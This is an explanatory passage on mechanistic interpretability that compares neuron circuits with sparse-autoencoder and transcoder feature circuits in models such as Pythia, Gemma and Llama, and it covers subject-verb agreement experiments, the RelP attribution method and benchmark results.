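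The closest equivalent for node masks comes from the IOI circuit in Llama 3.2 1B. Haider and colleagues examined its 58 remaining attention heads and found that some work like the name movers in GPT-2 small and others suppress the repeated name. They don't describe what any of the circuit's 23,193 neurons do.

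## Why did researchers replace neurons with learned features?

Mask learning can return a circuit of thousands of neurons without describing any of them. If most of those neurons respond to several unrelated things, describing them one by one may not help much. Since 2023, many researchers have therefore searched over learned features instead of neurons and attention heads. Their argument has four premises.

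| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| A circuit should be something a person can read | A goal |
| A circuit is no more readable than its nodes | Conceptual |
| Neurons are polysemantic | Empirical |
| Features are directions in activation space, and sparse training can recover them | Empirical |

If all four hold, a search should use the recovered features as its nodes. In a 2025 conference talk, Marks and colleagues described the goal as "a circuit where each node is human-interpretable and editable".

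A polysemantic neuron might still be readable in context, so a circuit could be more readable than its nodes are in isolation. If a neuron responds to plural nouns and to web addresses, only the plural nouns matter in a sentence about athletes and managers. Good evidence supports polysemanticity, though its extent varies between layers and models. The premise that sparse training recovers the model's features is harder to test, because the training always returns some set of directions, whether or not the model uses them.

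### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts an activation vector x into a much longer list f, in which most numbers are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and, separately, Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to language models in 2023. The version that Marks and colleagues trained computes:

f = ReLU(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f + b_D

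x = x̂ + ε

Each entry of f is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_D is that feature's direction. The vectors b_E and b_D are learned constants, and ε is the error, the part of x that the SAE fails to rebuild. Training minimises:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes the SAE to use only a few features at a time. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should represent.

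The earlier toy model, in which two neurons store three features, shows how this could help a circuit search. The features' directions are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). A search for the circuit that detects B has to keep both neurons. Suppose an SAE has learned exactly these three directions and uses them both to read and to rebuild the vector, with all constants at zero.

| Features present | Neuron values | SAE activations for A, B, C | Rebuilt vector | Error |
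|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0) |
| B and C | (−1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |

When only B is present, the search can return a single node that represents only B. When both B and C are present, the SAE identifies the right features but recovers only half of the vector.

The sparsity penalty also causes errors. If only B is present and the SAE gives it an activation of c, the loss is (1 − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the value Marks and colleagues used, the activation that minimizes the loss is 0.95 instead of the true value of 1.

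### Feature circuits for subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known comparison between learned features and what they called neurons, using the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. For Pythia they trained 19 SAEs, one for the word embeddings and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each of these vectors has 512 coordinates, and each SAE has 32,768 features. For Gemma they used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs with 16,384 features each.

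They then rewrote every activation vector as a sum of features plus the error. The sum equals the original vector, so the model's output doesn't change, but the search can now treat each feature and each error as a node. They scored the nodes with integrated gradients and kept those above a threshold. The task was subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence.

| Structure | Example | Correct next verb |
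|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | "are", not "is" |
| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | "like", not "likes" |
| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | "does", not "do" |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | "have", not "has" |

The researchers used mean ablation to measure faithfulness on new sentences. They ignored the first third of the circuit because early components mostly process particular words, and the new sentences contained different words.

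| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and error nodes that explain most of the behaviour | About 100 | About 500 |
| "Neurons" needed to explain half of it | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |
| Feature nodes to ablate to eliminate the behaviour | A few | A few |
| "Neurons" to ablate for the same effect | Hundreds | Thousands |

The last two rows give the completeness result. Features did much better on both measures, but the "neurons" were coordinates of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, the same vectors the SAEs were trained on. None of these vectors has a privileged basis, so the experiment mostly compared learned directions with arbitrary ones. It didn't test neurons in the strict sense. Arora and colleagues later did, and found that circuits of neurons could be about as small as circuits of SAE features.

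The feature search also had far more candidates at each token position in Pythia: about 623,000 features, compared with 9,728 coordinates in the other search. A larger set makes it easier to find a few candidates that fit a task closely.

### Error nodes

Feature circuits have low node counts partly because of error nodes. An error node in Pythia is a vector of 512 numbers, yet it counts as one node, just as a feature with a single number does. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also tested the circuits without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did limited damage, but removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness a circuit could reach.

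*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports a similar result for an agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating the residual-stream errors destroyed the model's performance. The errors may not contain information specific to agreement, however. The residual stream carries everything that later layers read, so removing part of it at several layers could disrupt almost any task.

People can't interpret error nodes. To produce circuits small enough to annotate by hand, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a node until faithfulness fell to 0.21. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, the resulting circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia, 17 of them error nodes, and 223 nodes in Gemma.

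The readable part of these circuits suggests a mechanism. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the beginning and end of the relative clause, and attention moves the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model uses it. Over 85% of the features also appear in the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, which suggests the models handle the two structures in much the same way. However, the circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21, so they explain only about a fifth of the behaviour.

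### Are the features easier to understand and use?

Marks and colleagues asked people to rate units in Pythia-70M for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters saw the tokens and passages that activated each unit most strongly, along with the predictions that changed most when the researchers ablated it.

| Units rated | "Neurons" | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
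| 30 most important for agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| 30 most important for classifying professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Raters found features that mattered to a task easier to interpret than random ones, but they scored the coordinates about the same in all three groups. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expected ratings from a more representative group to vary more. They also noticed that raters often described features by topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

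Marks and colleagues ran a more practical test with the profession classifier. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could learn to detect gender instead of profession. They then examined the features in the classifier's circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession, which in Pythia were 55 of 67.

The researchers had planned to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used labelled biographies to select the 55 neurons that contributed most to detecting gender. This gave the neuron method an advantage, since the person choosing features had no such labels. The table shows results for Pythia on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

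| Ablation | Predictions that match profession | Predictions that match gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 features, chosen by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 features, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time. Ablating the features brought the rate close to this, but ablating the neurons did not, because the neurons that contributed most to detecting gender also helped to identify the profession. In Gemma, ablating 43 neurons slightly worsened both figures.

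This is stronger evidence than the ratings because it shows that people's descriptions of the features were accurate enough to guide a successful change to the model. But these "neurons" again came from outside the MLP's hidden layer, so the result doesn't settle whether neurons in the strict sense would also fail.

### Why researchers moved from autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE describes the vectors that enter and leave an MLP, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature usually combines a very large number of neurons. To trace how an early feature affects a later one, a researcher has to follow the effect through all those neurons and their nonlinearities. For an ordinary MLP and a small change in the early feature, the effect is:

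effect = Σₙ (s · inₙ) × slopeₙ × (outₙ · t)

Here s is the direction of the early feature and t is the direction that the later feature reads. The vectors inₙ and outₙ are neuron n's input and output weights, and slopeₙ is the slope of its nonlinearity at the neuron's current value. The slope changes from prompt to prompt, and so does the apparent connection between the two features.

Suppose an early feature raises the inputs of two ReLU neurons by 1 each. Neuron 1 raises a later feature by the same amount, and neuron 2 lowers it by that amount.

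| Neurons active on the prompt | Effect on the later feature |
|---|---|
| Neuron 1 only | +1 |
| Neuron 2 only | −1 |
| Both | 0 |

A circuit found on one prompt may misrepresent how the model handles other prompts, and averaging over many prompts could hide a connection altogether. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an early feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. Testing one prompt can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

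A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the whole MLP. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts its output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

This is itself an MLP, but one with a much wider hidden layer in which few units are active at once. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector e, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector d, which it writes to the residual stream. At a single token position, the direct contribution of feature s to the input of a later feature t is:

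contribution = zₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

Only zₛ, the activation of feature s, depends on the prompt. If the connection strength (the dot product) is 0.5 and the activation is 3, the contribution is 1.5. For paths through attention, the contribution also depends on the head's output weights and on how strongly the head attends to the earlier token.

Researchers can therefore learn something about a transcoder feature without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues compared one feature's encoder vector in GPT-2 small with the embedding of every token and found that "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky" were among the best matches. The feature appeared to respond to Eastern European surnames, especially Polish ones.

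To check whether transcoder features are harder to interpret than SAE features, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, so transcoder features seem at least as interpretable. But a circuit built from transcoder features describes the transcoder's computation, and the MLP might reach a similar output in a different way.

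### Cross-layer transcoders and a test against real neurons

Models often strengthen the same information in several layers in a row, so a circuit can include many nearly identical features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to merge such repetitions. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

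a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k → ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the activations of the features that read it, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer, and the average path length from the input to the answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

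Ameisen and colleagues also tested the original MLP neurons of an 18-layer model. They set every neuron below an activation threshold to zero and measured how well the rest reproduced the model. They varied the threshold because strongly active neurons tend to be easier to interpret, but a lower threshold preserves more of the computation.

Both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed the neurons in reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and interpretability. When the largest cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million features, replaced all the MLPs, the top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The original model had answered these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure might be higher on easier text.

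This baseline is more relevant than the coordinates in Marks and colleagues' experiment, but it is not a neuron circuit search. Keeping every neuron would reproduce the model perfectly, so the losses come entirely from setting the weaker activations to zero. A circuit search would usually choose neurons by their effect on the output instead of their activation, and could set the rest to their average values. The test therefore shows that a model's most active neurons are a poor summary of its computation in general, but a well-chosen set might still account for one behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues expected graphs of raw neurons to "yield plenty of interesting insights".

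### How much of a prompt do the features explain?

Because the full replacement model matches the original only half the time, Ameisen and colleagues usually study a local replacement model, which they build for one prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that this version adds the reconstruction errors back to preserve the original MLP outputs. It matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but its graph includes unexplained error nodes that influence other nodes.

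In one example, the model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder, about 61% of the influence on this answer came from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, 37% came from the words of the prompt.

Errors can be much worse on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

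Transcoders also leave out part of the attention computation, because they replace the MLPs while the graphs take the model's attention patterns as fixed. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues with "Aunt", the graph shows that information from "Sally" leads to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show why an induction head attended to that name. Researchers who replace neurons with transcoder features therefore still need to understand attention heads.

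### When features are too narrow

Sparse training can also divide a concept among too many features, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each relevant feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. A larger dictionary (the set of features that an SAE or transcoder learns) can therefore explain more of the computation but make it harder to find a unit for the concept a researcher wants to study.

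Feature absorption occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. Suppose a model represents New York as the sum of two perpendicular directions, "US city" and "New York", each with an activation of 1. Using a separate feature for each direction adds 2 to the sum in the sparsity penalty. A single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the combined feature, and the "US city" feature stays inactive for New York. Ameisen and colleagues give a similar example, a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Researchers who relied on this feature in a circuit search could wrongly conclude that the model treats those two cities differently from other US cities.

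To deal with splitting, the researchers group related features by hand into what they call supernodes. In one prompt, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered, so the researchers treated them as one unit. Grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes the final circuit depend on human judgement about which features belong together.

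Some learned features are also polysemantic. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for a question about Michael Jordan, one feature responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. They kept it because its response to Jordan was relevant to the prompt. Polysemantic neurons might be usable if they were interpreted in context in the same way.

Nor are the graphs necessarily small. Even after automatic pruning, they often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

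### The cost and choice of a dictionary

A researcher can search a model's neurons immediately, but someone must train a dictionary before learned features can be searched. Marks and colleagues identified this training as the main obstacle to applying their method to larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two Gemma models.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Time on one H100 processor |
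|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | About 210 hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | About 3,844 hours |

A dictionary needs to be trained only once, since it can serve for many tasks. Researchers can also skip the training when a suitable dictionary is public. For instance, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced open cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and a Gemma model. But a new model, or a version changed by further training, may need a new dictionary or at least a check that the old one still works.

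The choice of dictionary also affects which circuit the search finds. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model with a known mechanism. The model computes its answer in several steps, but the cross-layer transcoder can represent the computation as a sum of single-step paths. The transcoder's output is correct, but the resulting circuit omits the intermediate steps. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this because one feature that writes to several layers may replace several separate features.

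The same investigation found preliminary evidence in real language models that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. The Copenhagen prompt may be an example. The per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If the original model does work this way, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read because it leaves out part of the mechanism.

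Two training runs of the same kind of dictionary can produce partly different features, so researchers have to check that a feature circuit reflects the model. They do this by changing the features' activations in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, such changes had similar effects in the local replacement model and the original one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over subsequent layers.

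## Do neuron circuits have to be larger than feature circuits?

One argument for learned features was that their circuits were smaller. Marks and colleagues needed far fewer features than "neurons" to explain subject-verb agreement, but those "neurons" were coordinates of vectors with no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with neurons in the strict sense, in work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, and found circuits about as small as those made of SAE features.

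Arora and colleagues took activations from the MLP's hidden layer instead of its output, and they replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP. They made these changes one at a time, so we can see roughly what each contributed.

### The same benchmark with a different vector

The researchers reused Marks and colleagues' code and their four kinds of sentence, but ran the tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Each kind had 300 training pairs and 40 held-out pairs. The metric was the logit difference between the two verb forms.

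For each type of unit, they used integrated gradients to score every unit on the training pairs and kept the k highest-scoring units. They mean-ablated the remaining units of that type and measured faithfulness and completeness on the held-out pairs. Repeating this for many values of k shows how large a circuit has to be to reach a given level of faithfulness or completeness.

They tested seven types of unit: neurons, the coordinates of three vectors (MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream), and SAE features for the same three vectors. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection. Each SAE has eight times as many features as its vector has coordinates, and Neuronpedia lists 32,768 features for one of them.

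| Units in Llama 3.1 8B | Per layer | In all 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output coordinates | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Neurons | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| SAE features for MLP outputs | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |

Neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Having more units to choose from is unlikely to explain this, since there are only 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates. SAE feature circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits at this stage, but the gap was much narrower than with output coordinates.

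The choice of coordinates can greatly affect circuit size. Suppose later layers get the information that the subject is plural from a single neuron, which writes one direction with 4,096 entries to the residual stream. If every entry contributes equally to the choice of verb, a search over output coordinates has to keep about 3,277 of them to preserve 80% of the effect, while a search over neurons preserves all of it with one node. Real neurons write less evenly, but most still write to many coordinates at once.

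### Why neurons need fewer nodes

Arora and colleagues think neurons do better because they form a privileged basis, and they support this with two observations about the scores.

The first is that neuron scores are more spread out, with more extreme values. Since the search takes the highest scores first, a few extreme scores make the circuit smaller. For example, if the total effect is 10, three units that contribute 4, 3 and 1 account for 80% of it, while it would take 80 units that contribute 0.1 each to reach the same share.

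Second, high-scoring neurons are spread more evenly over the layers than high-scoring MLP output coordinates, which are mostly in the last two layers, or those of the residual stream, which also tend to be late. Subject-verb agreement requires the model to encode the subject's number before it can predict the verb. In sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the top neurons at the subject were in layers 12 to 25, while those at the final word were in layers 18 to 31. A circuit drawn almost entirely from the last two layers would cover the prediction of the verb but omit most of the computation leading up to it.

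The first observation, that a few neurons have very high scores, doesn't explain much, though. It is close to saying that a small circuit is enough, which is the result it is supposed to explain. Arora and colleagues also speculate that gated MLPs let a model represent more features while keeping neuron activity sparse, but they don't test this.

### How RelP scores a neuron

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for finding which parts of an input led to a network's output. Arora and colleagues developed it independently at about the same time and adopted the name RelP.

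An ordinary gradient measures what a tiny change to a neuron would do. RelP instead tries to divide the output that the model actually produced among the units that contributed to it. It runs the model normally, then computes gradients as if three quantities were constants:

- the number by which each normalisation step divides the vector,
- the attention weights,
- the sigmoid factor in the Swish function (also called SiLU), which computes z × σ(z).

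A neuron's score is its activation, or the change in its activation between two prompts, multiplied by the resulting gradient. Freezing these quantities makes most of the model linear, so one backward pass is enough. The researchers use this simplified model only for scoring and test the circuits on the original model.

The Swish function shows why freezing helps. The table compares its output with two estimates of how much the input z contributed to it.

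| z | Actual output | z × ordinary gradient | z × gradient with σ(z) frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.18 | −0.24 |

The frozen version is exact in both cases. The ordinary gradient overstates the contribution when z is 2 and gets the sign wrong when z is −2.

Freezing doesn't make a gated MLP fully linear, because each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose the gate side is 2 and the up side is 3, so the activation is 6. The gradient with respect to the gate side is 3, so the gate side contributes 2 × 3 = 6. The up side also contributes 3 × 2 = 6. The total is 12, twice the activation. The half rule halves both gradients, so each side contributes 3 and the total is 6.

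Without the half rule, a path through one gated MLP would count twice and a path through five would count 32 times, which would inflate the scores of early neurons. Arora and colleagues prove that the rule removes this error. Once the three quantities are frozen, doubling the input to a gated MLP quadruples its output. For any function with this property, multiplying the input by the gradient gives exactly twice the output (a case of Euler's theorem), so halving the gradient gives the right total. The proof applies to scores that use a neuron's whole activation, but scores based on the change between two prompts don't necessarily add up exactly.

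If the attention weights are frozen, a neuron's attribution score leaves out its effect on where later heads attend. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work by changing where later heads attend. Subject-verb agreement is an easier case because the model can pass along the subject's number in the information a head copies.

### Which change mattered more?

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching, which measures effects directly, on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. They summed the scores over all coordinates of each vector, so these results are evidence that RelP estimates the effect of a whole MLP well, but not that it does so for single neurons.

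They also repeated Marks and colleagues' agreement experiment in Pythia-70M, replacing integrated gradients with RelP, a better scoring method. The result hardly changed. About 100 features explained most of the behaviour, and about 1,500 coordinates were still needed to explain half of it. This result and the hundredfold difference that Arora and colleagues found before they introduced RelP suggest that the choice of vector mattered more than the scoring method, although the two teams used very different models.

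RelP then closed the remaining gap in Llama, where about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four kinds of sentence. It helped SAE features for MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help those for the residual stream.

The figure of 200 counts a neuron once for each token position where it appears. In the "secretaries" sentences, for example, neuron 12056 in layer 19 has a high score at the subject, the preposition and the final word, so it can be counted three times. There are therefore probably fewer than 200 different neurons.

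Neurons matched the SAEs even though the comparison favoured the SAEs in two ways. An SAE's whole error vector counted as a single node, as in Marks and colleagues' experiment, and there were more than twice as many SAE units as neurons to choose from in each layer.

### Other data and other models

Researchers can't always write an altered version of each prompt, so Arora and colleagues also scored neurons using only the original sentences, multiplying the gradient by the neuron's whole activation instead of its change between two prompts. This makes the search harder because neurons that carry no information about the subject's number can still get high scores. For example, a neuron with an activation of 7 on both versions of a sentence gets a score of zero from paired data but can get a high score from unpaired data.

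Neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP further reduced the number of neurons needed. Both findings also held under zero ablation. But the sentences came from the same templates, so this experiment shows that the method can work without altered prompts but doesn't show whether it works on ordinary text.

The researchers also tested paired data in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller one, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Neurons came close to SAE features in both models. In the smaller model, SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features gave similar results, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the SAEs being too narrow.

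### How much does the circuit have to explain?

Selecting the units with the largest estimated effects from hundreds of thousands can't by itself explain why such a small set has a large effect. Arora and colleagues selected the MLP output coordinates in the same way and needed about 100 times as many. They also measured the scores on sentences that they hadn't used to choose the units.

A more serious limitation is that a circuit has to do very little to succeed on the benchmark. Within each template, the two sentences in a pair differ only in the subject's number. Mean ablation preserves whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to carry whether the subject is singular or plural.

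*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* shows that that information can take up very little room. The one attention head in its Pythia-1B circuit has a 256-dimensional output, and a single direction within it accounted for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement. Changing the other 255 dimensions made almost no difference. But a task that needs several facts at once could require many more neurons, and the number of neurons might grow faster than the number of features.

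The neuron circuits also leave out attention. When neurons are the nodes, the experimenters ablate only neurons, and the attention heads still process whatever reaches them normally. The baseline for faithfulness is the model with all of its neurons ablated and its attention still running. The 200 neurons therefore account only for the MLPs' contribution to agreement. SAE features for MLP outputs are also the fairest comparison for this reason, since ablating the residual stream is a much harsher test.

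The choice of metric also affects circuit size. Haider and colleagues kept 87,728 neurons for a simple pronoun task in the same Llama model. They also masked attention, and they trained their masks partly to match the full model's predictions over the whole vocabulary. They didn't look for the smallest possible circuit, so the two numbers don't conflict, but the difference shows that there is no single answer to how many neurons a simple grammatical choice requires.

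We also don't know whether neuron circuits match SAE feature circuits in size on other tasks. Arora and colleagues traced neuron circuits for several other tasks, including one where the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but they didn't compare the size of those circuits with that of feature circuits in the same model.

### From a list of neurons to a graph

A list of neurons doesn't show how they influence each other, so Arora and colleagues also scored the edges among the top 1,000 neurons. For each edge, they estimated the share of the later neuron's activation that came from the earlier one and multiplied it by the later neuron's score. For example, if the later neuron has an activation of 4, of which the earlier neuron supplied 1, and a score of 0.8, the edge's score is 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2.

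One version of RelP counts only the direct effect of an earlier neuron on a later one, by blocking gradients through the MLPs in between. Another version also includes influence that passes through those MLPs. The direct version did better. A likely reason is that the other version double counts. If neuron A affects C only through B, it scores the edge from A to C as well as the two edges that carry the influence. Both the direct version and the neuron scores outperformed integrated gradients.

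The best method needed roughly 100,000 edges to exceed a faithfulness of 0.8, an average of 100 for each of the 1,000 neurons. The top 200 nodes were nearly enough on their own, and 200 nodes can have at most 19,900 edges among them. The two tests aren't identical, but ranking edges seems to have been a much less efficient way to find a circuit than ranking neurons.

The edge test also evaluates edges only indirectly. The researchers removed a neuron once it had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, then ablated the removed neurons as before. By their description, the score depends on which neurons remain, so it doesn't show that the model would still work if those neurons could influence each other only through the selected edges. The evidence that neuron circuits are small is therefore good for the number of nodes but much weaker for the graph as a whole.

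### RelP on a broader benchmark

To test RelP on other tasks, Arora and colleagues used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. It scores a method over circuits of every size. If C(k) is the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges, the score is

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − faithfulness(C(k))| dk

Lower scores are better. A method would score 0.1 if its circuits had a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size, and also if they had a faithfulness of 1.1 at every size, since the metric also penalises circuits that exaggerate the behaviour. The table gives results for Llama 3.1. The last two tasks are science exam questions.

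| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching on edges | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients on edges, varying the input | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

On average, RelP only ties with attribution patching on this benchmark, although Arora and colleagues call it the best-performing attribution method. It has the sole best score only on the harder science questions, and it shares the best score on IOI and arithmetic. They also report whichever variant of RelP did best, which gives it a slight advantage. RelP seems to do about as well as the best existing methods while using less compute than integrated gradients.

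The nodes in this benchmark are attention heads and whole MLPs. The results are evidence that RelP works on tasks other than agreement, but they don't show whether neurons give small circuits on those tasks.

### Comparisons and replications since then

The tests in Llama and Gemma compared neurons with SAEs, but many circuit researchers had already moved to transcoders, so it remained open whether transcoder circuits would be smaller. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) has since compared transcoders with neurons as units for attribution graphs. One family of transcoders did better than neurons at practical sizes, and another did not. Arora and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a new kind of learned feature should compare it with neurons.

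The study of Pythia-1B is the closest thing to an independent replication. Its researchers used RelP to rank neurons on subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase, added a few neurons that another method had identified, and removed those that made little difference. The resulting circuit has 18 neurons and one head. They tested it in two ways, starting from an average gap of 3.48 between the log probabilities of the right and wrong verbs.

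| Test | Gap afterwards | Circuit's score | Score for every neuron in the same layers and positions, plus the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the circuit to its average activations | 0.76 | 78% | 83% |
| Give the circuit its activations from the sentence with the opposite number | −2.29 | 83% | 88% |

In the second test, a gap of −3.48 would mean the model had switched completely to the other verb form. The circuit did almost as well as a set with about 6,000 times as many neurons. It also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with scores of 73% and 82%. These results are better evidence about ordinary text than the results on templates. The circuit failed on templates with an added adverb.

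Pythia's MLPs have no gates, so a neuron circuit can be small without the gated design that Arora and colleagues suggested might help. But the researchers studied only one route through the model, chose some neurons by hand and didn't compare the circuit with learned features. Their result is evidence that a few neurons can control agreement, but it doesn't show that neurons and features need equally large circuits.

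They also found that circuit size changes during training. They counted how many neurons at the subject position were needed to reach 50% on both tests. In Pythia-1B the number was about 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000, although the model had learned agreement by step 2,000. In ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M, trained from different random starting points, the number generally fell and then levelled off around halfway through training. In two of them it rose sharply again at the points where the training loss had spiked.

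## Can people understand the neurons that a search returns?

A circuit of 200 neurons can account for a behaviour and still be hard to read, because each neuron may be polysemantic. The prompts in a circuit search are usually narrow, so they may activate a neuron for only one of its meanings. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to plural subjects and to dates. If the prompts are subject-verb agreement sentences with no dates, the neuron seems to detect only plurals, and suppressing it pushes the model towards singular verbs, as expected. But in a newspaper article, dates might cause most of the neuron's activity, and suppressing it there could affect something quite different.

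A description of a neuron's role in one task can be correct without predicting what the neuron does elsewhere. This description is enough to explain or change the model's behaviour on that task. But a researcher who wants to reuse it in another circuit, or to monitor the neuron on ordinary text, needs to know what the neuron represents in general.

### The Texas circuit

Arora and colleagues studied task roles in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers at Anthropic had already traced this kind of question in Claude Haiku with cross-layer transcoders and found that the model first works out the state and then its capital.

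For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. Neurons that are always active reveal little about capitals, though the model may still depend on them.

The search returned 257 neurons, which earlier work had already labeled automatically. For each neuron, a language model had written 20 candidate descriptions of the text that activates it, and the label was the description that best helped a second model predict the neuron's activations. The researchers picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4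 and 4.

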